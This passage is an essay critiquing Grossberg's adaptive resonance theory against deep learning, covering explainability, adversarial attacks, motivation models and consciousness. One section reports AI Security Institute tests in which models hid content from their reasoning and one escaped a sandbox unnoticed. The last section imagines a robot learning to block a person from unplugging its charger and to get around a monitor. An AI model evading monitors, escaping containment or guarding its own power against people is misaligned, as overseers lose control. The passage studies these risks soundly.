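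Developers can also avoid the problem by leaving the weights fixed between updates. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that companies update language models centrally, every few weeks or months, instead of after each conversation. Between updates a model can't forget catastrophically, because its weights don't change. The company can test each new version before releasing it and keep the old one if the new one is worse. A hospital that uses a fixed model therefore faces little of the risk that Grossberg calls unreliability.

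But a fixed model has the opposite weakness. Grossberg (2023), in *How children learn to understand language meanings*, complains that ChatGPT "cannot learn anything after its parameters are frozen". His example is the first outbreak of a new disease while many people are ill with other diseases. That is too sweeping, since a language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but it doesn't retain what it learns. For a chatbot, this is mostly an inconvenience. A robot that has to learn something new every day and remember it, with no stored data and no engineers to test each update, would be much better off with ART's kind of learning, provided ART could learn what the robot needs to know.

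### Whether anyone can read the rules

Grossberg's example of explainable AI is predicting how long a patient will stay in hospital. Fuzzy ARTMAP can turn its categories into if-then rules about symptoms, treatments and test results, and a doctor can check whether the rules make sense. This is an advantage over a deep network when there are a few dozen measurements and a few dozen rules.

Images are much harder. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) trained the algorithm on four standard collections of small pictures, showing it each picture once. They then took the test pictures it classified correctly and let an attacker who could see all its weights change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range. The last column of the table gives its accuracy on the changed pictures.

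| Pictures | Training pictures | Categories | Correct | Correct after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS digits | 7,291 | about 6,000 | 92.3% | 0.5% |
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | about 56,000 | 94.9% | 31.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 60,000 | about 57,000 | 80.7% | 0.9% |
| EMNIST letters | 124,800 | about 114,000 | 80.8% | 12.2% |

On MNIST the network formed almost as many categories as there were pictures. Each picture has 784 pixels, so each rule gives a range of brightness for each of the 784, and the whole set of rules contains about 44 million ranges. Anyone can read a rule, but it is usually close to a single stored picture. It can be used to explain that a picture was classed as a 7 because it resembles a stored 7, but not what makes something a 7. Cairns and colleagues used a high vigilance of 0.9 because the network resisted attacks best at that setting. A lower setting would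 give fewer categories, but accuracy was poor below 0.5.

A designer could give fuzzy ARTMAP more meaningful features than pixels. But if a deep network supplied those features, fuzzy ARTMAP's rules would be only as readable as they are.

In the 2020 paper, Grossberg quotes the complaint that deep learning is "easy to fool". The last column shows that fuzzy ARTMAP is also easy to fool. Cairns and colleagues tried to defend it by training it on altered pictures, but afterwards altered pictures could match their categories better than clean ones did. An operator who took a close match as a sign of a reliable answer would then trust the wrong answers most. Because the categories are explicit boxes, the team could at least measure how boxes for different classes came to overlap. This is a good argument that people can diagnose ART, but the results also show that a network can be explainable in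 Grossberg's sense and still not deserve trust.

Nobody can read a large language model as a list of rules, but researchers can trace some of what happens inside one. In 2025 a team at Anthropic studied how a model identified the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features that represented Texas, and when they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The team got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

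To monitor a model, developers rely heavily on the reasoning it writes down as it works. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an article from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI system reviews another's actions and written reasoning. AISI uses the word "monitorability" for how well this can work. In the full report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitorability possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

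The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

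In another test, the institute told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it still refused to try in 64% of the runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

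These results support Grossberg's charge better than anything in the 2020 paper. A fuzzy ARTMAP rule is part of the calculation that produces the answer, whereas a language model's written reasoning can leave out part of the calculation. Models also increasingly don't need to write their reasoning down. Grossberg is right that the most capable systems are hard to explain and getting harder, but he hasn't shown that ART would stay readable if it could do the same tasks.

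### What ART has done in practice

Grossberg's favourite industrial example is Boeing's design-retrieval system, which let engineers look for a similar existing part before designing a new one. By his account, it used ART to organise millions of parts, each described by a long list of features. Boeing used the system in designing the 777, which first flew in 1994. The Boeing team also built the first dedicated ART hardware, which combined optics and electronics. The retrieval system was an impressive use of ART for its time, but Grossberg doesn't report how often it found the right part or how it compared with an ordinary database search.

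Grossberg's ARTSCENE model identifies the type of scene in a photograph. It classifies the overall texture, then attends to the large textured regions one by one, and finally combines the votes of all the categories. He writes that ARTSCENE cut the error rate of rival models by 16.15% when he and Tsung-Ren Huang published it in 2009. This was three years before deep learning transformed image recognition, so the rivals were not modern deep networks. He also lists many other uses of ART, including signature verification, sonar, air-quality monitoring and predicting the strength of concrete. These are mostly problems where engineers already know which measurements matter, which is where ART should do well.

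Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of an ART system against modern networks on large vision or language tasks. On MNIST, a small, old image dataset, fuzzy ARTMAP's 94.9% accuracy is well below the 99% that deep networks passed in the 1990s, though those networks went through the training images many times.

*Deep ARTMAP* (Melton, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory by joining several ART modules into a hierarchy, so that the word "bird" can correspond to many photographs and each photograph to many recordings of song. The paper provides an algorithm and software but no experiments, and the user has to choose how to transform the data at each level, which is much of what deep learning does automatically.

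Grossberg attributes deep learning's success partly to fast computers and huge databases, but says the main reason is that many of its applications are "model-independent problems that any reasonable model can handle". If that were true, an ART system should handle them too, and a single strong result on a standard language or vision test would support his case more than the list of 17 differences. A lack of money may partly explain why nobody has produced one, and he does ask for resources like Google DeepMind's.

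### ChatSOME, the 2026 book and the mathematics test

Grossberg's alternative to ChatGPT is ChatSOME, where SOME stands for "Self-Organizing MEaning". He introduced it in 2023 to explain how a child learns short sentences, and in 2025 he extended it to large numbers of scenes and sentences.

Suppose a child watches her mother throw a ball and hears "Mommy throws the ball". The child has already learned to look where her mother is looking. Visual categories for the mother, the throw and the ball become active one after another, and a working memory stores them in order. A second working memory stores the words, with the strongest activity for the first word and the weakest for the last, so that the child can repeat them in order. The network compresses each sequence into a single category and links the two categories, so that seeing the event can call up the sentence and vice versa. Connections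 to emotional centres add the child's feelings about her mother and help keep her attention on her mother's face.

The model includes a proposal for how a child separates "ball" from "the ball". "The" appears with so many other words that it predicts little about what the child is seeing, so attention suppresses it and "ball" becomes linked to the object.

Grossberg and his colleagues had already simulated many of the parts. One model of visual search, for example, reproduced data from experiments on how people use familiar surroundings to find an object. The 2025 paper describes how the parts would work together but doesn't simulate the whole. Grossberg says he is offering "heuristic explanations" and refers readers to earlier articles for the details. He doesn't report a system that has learned a language, so there is nothing yet to compare with ChatGPT's output. The paper's title describes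 how brains "learn large language models", but by this he means the large store of sentences that a person acquires, not a program like ChatGPT. He expects modelling all of human language to take many scientists many years.

Grossberg has since taken the argument to a wider audience in *Your Creative Brain and AI* (2026), which Oxford University Press published in June. The book covers art, music and language, and its last chapter contrasts deep learning with adaptive resonance. The publisher again promises a "blueprint", this time for autonomous adaptive intelligence, and Grossberg used the word himself in the 2025 paper. In *BU Professor Stephen Grossberg Publishes New Book*, an announcement from his university's Hariri Institute, he says the book is for anyone curious about how the brain's ways of creating meaning "differ fundamentally from AI algorithms".

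ChatSOME addresses the real question of whether a system that learns only from text can understand what the words refer to. But Grossberg goes further and says that large language models have no intelligence. As evidence, he cites a test in which leading models averaged less than 5% on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. That result was already out of date when his paper appeared on 30 July 2025. Earlier that month, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

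Newer models have gone further, and GPT-6 Astra can solve some hard problems without writing down its working. These systems may have other shortcomings, but they can clearly do difficult mathematics.

Mathematicians can also rely on an AI's proof without knowing how the AI found it, as long as Lean, a program that checks every logical step, accepts the proof. Doctors have no equivalent way to check a diagnosis, so they have much more reason to want the kind of explanation Grossberg asks for.

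## Consciousness, emotion and values in the design for autonomous machines

A classifier such as fuzzy ARTMAP can label a banana sweet or bitter, but it has no goals that would lead it to pick one up. An autonomous machine also needs motivations that change with its circumstances and a way to turn choices into movements. Grossberg has separate models for each.

### How MOTIVATOR chooses and acts

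The main model of motivation is MOTIVATOR, short for "Matching Objects To Internal VAlues Triggers Option Revaluations". Dranias, Grossberg and Bullock (2007) built it to explain how animals choose whatever best satisfies their current needs. In the 2020 companion paper, Grossberg explains it using the simplest kind of conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a neutral event with food or a shock.

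Suppose a monkey sees a light shortly before it gets some juice. The light activates an object category in the temporal lobe, and the juice activates a value category in the amygdala, a brain region important for emotion. After enough pairings, the connection from the object category to the value category is strong enough for the light alone to trigger much of the reaction that the juice caused.

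The value category also receives signals from the hypothalamus, which monitors the body's needs. These signals rise and fall with hunger, and the light's value changes with them. A hungry monkey responds strongly to the light, while a monkey that has had enough to drink still recognises it but hardly cares about it.

The choice takes place in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, where cells respond to particular combinations of an object and a value. Each cell receives one signal directly from the object category and another through the amygdala, and it fires when the two arrive together. Feedback then strengthens the object category, which draws attention to the valued object and away from competing objects. Grossberg calls the sustained state of this loop a cognitive-emotional resonance. In his theory, this resonance lets a person feel an emotion and know what caused it.

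The orbitofrontal cell also triggers the learned response, such as reaching for the juice. For the reach, Grossberg has another model, VITE, which he and Daniel Bullock published in 1988. In simplified form, its rule is

dP/dt = G × max(T − P, 0).

T is the position the arm should reach, P is its present position, and G is a "GO signal" that sets how much energy goes into the movement. If a shoulder muscle has to shorten by 30 millimetres and a wrist muscle by 10, the shoulder muscle shortens three times as fast and the two finish together. Doubling G speeds up the whole movement without changing its path. This is an example of what Grossberg means by explainable, because an engineer who reads T − P knows where the hand is going and how far it has left to move.

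### Learning from surprise

The amygdala handles rewards that the animal expects. When a reward is unexpected, the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, release a burst of dopamine. Grossberg calls this burst a "Now Print" signal because it causes many parts of the brain to learn what has just happened.

The evidence comes from Wolfram Schultz's recordings of dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells fired in a burst when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired in a burst at the light but not at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due.

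Steve Byrnes, the AI alignment researcher who questioned Grossberg on the Numenta forum, explains the standard reading of these results in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021). Dopamine signals a reward prediction error:

error = (reward now + value now) − previous value.

"Value" here means the reward still to come. If the juice is worth 1 and the monkey expects nothing, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light raises the value from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 occurs when the light appears. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if it doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

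Grossberg and his colleagues proposed a circuit for this subtraction in 1999, which Grossberg (2016) reviews in *Neural Dynamics of the Basal Ganglia during Perceptual, Cognitive, and Motor Learning*. One pathway excites the dopamine cells as soon as the light appears. Another contains cells with many different delays, and through learning it comes to inhibit the dopamine cells just when the juice is due. Juice that arrives on time has no net effect. Late juice produces a dip at the expected time and a burst when it arrives. Early juice produces a burst and no dip, because the light has already left working memory. The simulations match recordings in all these cases, which strongly supports the circuit as an account of timing.

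A robot wouldn't need this circuit to learn from surprise, though. The formula comes from temporal-difference learning, an algorithm Richard Sutton invented in the 1980s, which programmers can use without modeling the brain.

Reward learning also limits what ART can guarantee. ART protects categories by learning only from matches, but Grossberg accepts that the basal ganglia learn from errors, as do the circuits that calibrate movement. The basal ganglia have to learn this way because a light that stops predicting juice should lose its value. A machine could therefore keep all its learned categories while its goals changed substantially.

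### Byrnes's disagreement

Byrnes had read the book twice before he wrote to Grossberg. He was mainly interested in how people might control a machine that learned the way the cortex does, so he wanted to know where an animal's goals come from. He told Grossberg that his own views had ended up close to MOTIVATOR in many respects, "especially on the key issue" of how the brain calculates reward prediction errors.

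In *Supplement to dopamine post* (2021), Byrnes writes that the two accounts agree that the hypothalamus and brainstem calculate the actual reward with the amygdala's help, parts of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia predict it, and the brain subtracts the prediction from the actual reward. He also credits MOTIVATOR with explaining how the same food can attract a hungry animal and repel a full one, which he thought a rival model could not do.

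Byrnes objects mainly to the way MOTIVATOR connects the amygdala to the hypothalamus. Dranias and colleagues treat the two like a pair of layers in an ART network. The hypothalamus sends up a pattern of bodily signals, and the amygdala learns categories for these patterns and sends expectations back down. Byrnes thinks ART is a reasonable model of the cortex, which has to discover categories that genes could not specify in advance. But in his view the hypothalamus offers a fixed, inherited list of reactions, such as flinching, laughing and salivating, so the amygdala only has to learn when to press the "flinch button", not what flinching consists of.

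He gives the example of someone who has learned that a red light means an electric shock. The person is calm when the light comes on, so every signal from the hypothalamus indicates that all is well. The amygdala needs to override those signals at once, but under ART's matching rule an expectation alone can't make cells fire. This looks like a real problem. Grossberg could answer that the light has its own learned path to the amygdala, but he would still have to explain how the amygdala then changes the state of the hypothalamus.

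Byrnes has two smaller objections. He doubts that connections inside the hypothalamus learn in the way the model requires, and thinks they change by inherited rules, such as one that makes an animal more aggressive after it wins several fights. He also thinks that different dopamine signals train different parts of the brain and that the amygdala can't learn without dopamine, whereas Dranias and colleagues used a mechanism without dopamine for learning between the amygdala and hypothalamus.

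He had only skimmed the 2007 paper and warned that he "could be way off-base". In January 2023 he wrote in a notice added to his main post that it contained "important errors", mostly about which parts of the brain do what, although he still believed much of the larger picture.

Grossberg replied on the Numenta forum, congratulating Byrnes on a "serious endeavor" and pointing him to a list of Grossberg's own articles. He said he knew of no other model that explained as wide a range of data about emotion in healthy people and patients, and he wanted to hear about anything Byrnes's model could explain that those articles had not. That is a fair test of a theory of the brain, but his reply doesn't answer the objection about the red light or any of the others.

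The dispute affects how designers would check such a machine. If Byrnes is right, they could list its basic reactions and inspect them before switching it on. But the machine would learn its value categories from experience if the MOTIVATOR model is correct, so someone would have to keep checking what it had learned.

### SOVEREIGN and its successor

SOVEREIGN combines reward learning with vision, memory and navigation. Its name stands for Self-Organizing, Vision, Expectation, Recognition, Emotion, Intelligent, Goal-oriented Navigation. William Gnadt and Grossberg published it in 2008 after testing it on a simulated animal in a virtual plus-shaped maze. Each of the maze's four corridors had a triangle, star, cross or square at its end.

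At first the animal wandered. It might head for the triangle until a movement at the side of its view made it turn towards the star. As it explored, it remembered the objects it had seen in one working memory and its movements in another. It learned each route as a series of angles turned and distances travelled. When a route led to the reward, reinforcement strengthened the plan behind it, so the animal came to take the efficient route instead of roundabout ones. It could still react if something unexpected appeared.

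*The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2* (Grossberg, 2019) reports that, in later experiments, people in virtual mazes also chose detours and shortcuts as if they had learned a graph of angles and distances. This supports the model of route learning, but SOVEREIGN's maze is a much weaker demonstration of autonomous intelligence. Grossberg describes the maze as perhaps the simplest environment that needs all of SOVEREIGN's parts, and one of those parts, turning the head towards movement, ran on an ordinary algorithm instead of a neural circuit.

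Grossberg argues that the same mechanisms would work in far more complicated surroundings because ART keeps its memories stable however many it acquires. But a robot in a busy street also has to recognise what is there, and fuzzy ARTMAP has trouble recognising even small pictures of clothing.

SOVEREIGN2 would add many abilities that the original lacks, such as tracking moving targets with its eyes, recognising an object from any angle, using tools, and timing its actions. It would also share attention with a teacher, so that each robot in a classroom could learn a skill by watching from its own seat. Grossberg and his colleagues had modelled these abilities separately over about 40 years. The 2019 paper is a "roadmap" for combining them, and Grossberg says the work will need a sustained research programme. He sounded more confident in his 2021 article for engineers, which said that architectures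 of this kind "have already been developed" and are "ready for technological implementation". That may be true of single parts, like the reaching controller that has run on real robots, but a test in one small virtual maze is very little evidence that the whole design would work.

### Resonance and consciousness

Grossberg didn't set out to explain consciousness. As ART developed, he noticed that the resonances in his models seemed to correspond to particular experiences, and he concluded that all conscious states are resonant states. His book classifies six kinds of resonance, which the 2019 paper also lists:

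| Resonance | Conscious experience it supports |
|---|---|
| Surface-shroud | Seeing an object or scene |
| Feature-category | Recognising an object or scene |
| Stream-shroud | Hearing a sound or voice |
| Spectral-pitch-and-timbre | Recognising a sound or voice |
| Item-list | Recognising speech and language |
| Cognitive-emotional | Feeling an emotion and knowing its source |

A "shroud" is attention spread over the shape of an object. When someone sees a cup, cells that represent its visible surface excite cells in the parietal cortex that represent where to attend, and these excite the surface cells in return. If the cup is familiar, a feature-category resonance develops at the same time and synchronises with this feedback loop, so the person sees the cup and knows what it is.

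In Grossberg's theory, every conscious state is a resonance, but some resonances are unconscious. One stabilises the cells that an animal uses to find its way, and another helps to open the gates in the basal ganglia that let a thought or action proceed. Grossberg argues that these resonances stay unconscious because their loops contain no cells that respond to features from the senses, whether outer senses like vision or inner ones like those behind emotion. Some brain processes never resonate. In the VITE model of arm movement, the difference between the target and present positions (T − P) falls to zero when the arm reaches its target, so a perfect match leaves no activity to sustain a resonance.

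In *A Unified Neural Theory of Conscious Seeing, Hearing, Feeling, and Knowing* (2020), Grossberg also proposes that consciousness evolved to guide action, or in his phrase, that "seeing is for reaching". Blood vessels and the blind spot leave gaps in the image on the retina. The brain fills these gaps in stages, and an animal that reached for something based on an early stage could make a disastrous mistake. In his account, resonance starts only at a stage that is complete enough to act on, and the animal becomes conscious of that stage.

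The effects of damage to the parietal cortex support part of this account. Patients may ignore things on one side and often have trouble reaching, which suggests that attention and action share mechanisms. The theory gives a good reason for a brain to have a signal that means "ready to act on", but it doesn't explain why that signal should feel like anything. A robot could use a single digit to mark an image as finished, and wait to move until the digit was 1.

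Grossberg's 2020 paper is a reply to Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, who reviewed 13 of the most influential theories of consciousness and complained that the field lacked strict criteria for testing them against evidence. They proposed "hard criteria" for judging, for instance, how a theory deals with very small and very large networks, and with the fact that different physical systems can carry out the same function.

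Their hardest criterion for Grossberg's theory to meet concerns "unfolding". ART depends on feedback, in which signals travel round a loop. But an engineer can replace a loop that runs for 100 steps with 100 layers that pass signals only forward, and the new network will produce the same outputs. If the looped network is conscious and the unfolded one isn't, no behavioural test could detect the difference.

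Grossberg rejects the whole approach. He says that theories of the mind progress by explaining large amounts of data, and he lists phenomena that ART models have already explained, including binocular rivalry, in which the eyes receive different images and people see one and then the other. He also cites the model's prediction that a good match produces fast gamma rhythms and a bad mismatch produces slower beta rhythms, which later recordings from several brain areas supported. Finally, he says that nobody can unfold ART's combination of learning, expectation, attention and resonance into a network without feedback.

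The gamma result is impressive, but it supports the account of matching, which could be correct even if resonance had nothing to do with consciousness. Grossberg's answer on unfolding is weaker. He has a good practical point that the unfolded network would be enormous and useless for a lifetime of learning. But Doerig and colleagues only need it to match the original for a limited period, such as the length of an experiment, and anyone who can simulate an ART circuit step by step for that long can also write the steps out as layers.

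Grossberg does not say that a machine would be conscious. He comes closest in the 2019 paper, where he writes that SOVEREIGN2 will include states "that in humans support consciousness". Closer To Truth lists machine consciousness as a question that his theory raises. A robot with a camera and a surface-shroud resonance would meet both of his stated conditions, because it would have a resonance that includes sensory features. But he presents these conditions as necessary for consciousness, not sufficient, so the theory leaves open whether such a robot would be conscious.

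### Whether the machine would have good goals

Two statements in the book's publicity, both included in Grossberg's email *My Magnum Opus about how our brains make our minds*, suggest that a brain-like machine would also behave well. According to the publisher's description, the book explains why human brains are "biased towards the good", and values are therefore more than a matter of viewpoint. Grossberg writes in his own note that technologies which emulate people "can thus harmoniously interact with" them.

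The email gives no mechanism for the bias towards the good, and a search of Grossberg's papers found none. The nearest thing in his models is conditioning, through which an animal learns to approach what has satisfied its needs and avoid what has hurt it. This biases the animal towards what is good for itself, which may be bad for others. The same email says the book explains learned helplessness, self-punishing behaviour and many irrational decisions, so even by Grossberg's account, an animal with a normal brain can learn to act against its own interests.

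Even if human brains have a moral bias, a machine would have one only if somebody built it in. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes traces people's judgements of good and bad back to innate drives, such as the drive to eat when hungry. A robot has only the innate drives its designers choose. A household robot with a drive to keep its battery charged will learn to value the charger. If one member of the family keeps unplugging it, ordinary conditioning will teach the robot to avoid that person, or to block the socket if that has worked before. Its object categories would be accurate and its memory stable, and an engineer could trace every step from the drive to the movement of the arm.

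Grossberg's note infers that machines that emulate human beings will get on with them. This is also doubtful, because even human beings often fail to get on with each other. The best support for the inference is his work on joint attention, since a robot that follows a person's gaze can work out what the person is trying to do. But in Grossberg's own example of learning by observation, a bat watches another bat fly to a reward that the watching bat wants for itself. Cells in the watching bat's hippocampus track the other bat's position, and it can then take the same route.

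Being able to read a machine's categories also does not ensure that its goals are good. Suppose a monitor could detect that the household robot was about to block the socket before its arm moved. The monitor could stop the arm every time, but the robot would still have the drive that made blocking the socket worthwhile, and it might find another way to protect its charger. Readable categories would help operators notice the problem and perhaps step in before any harm was done. Someone would still have to decide what goals the robot should have, and MOTIVATOR leaves that decision to whoever chooses the drives.
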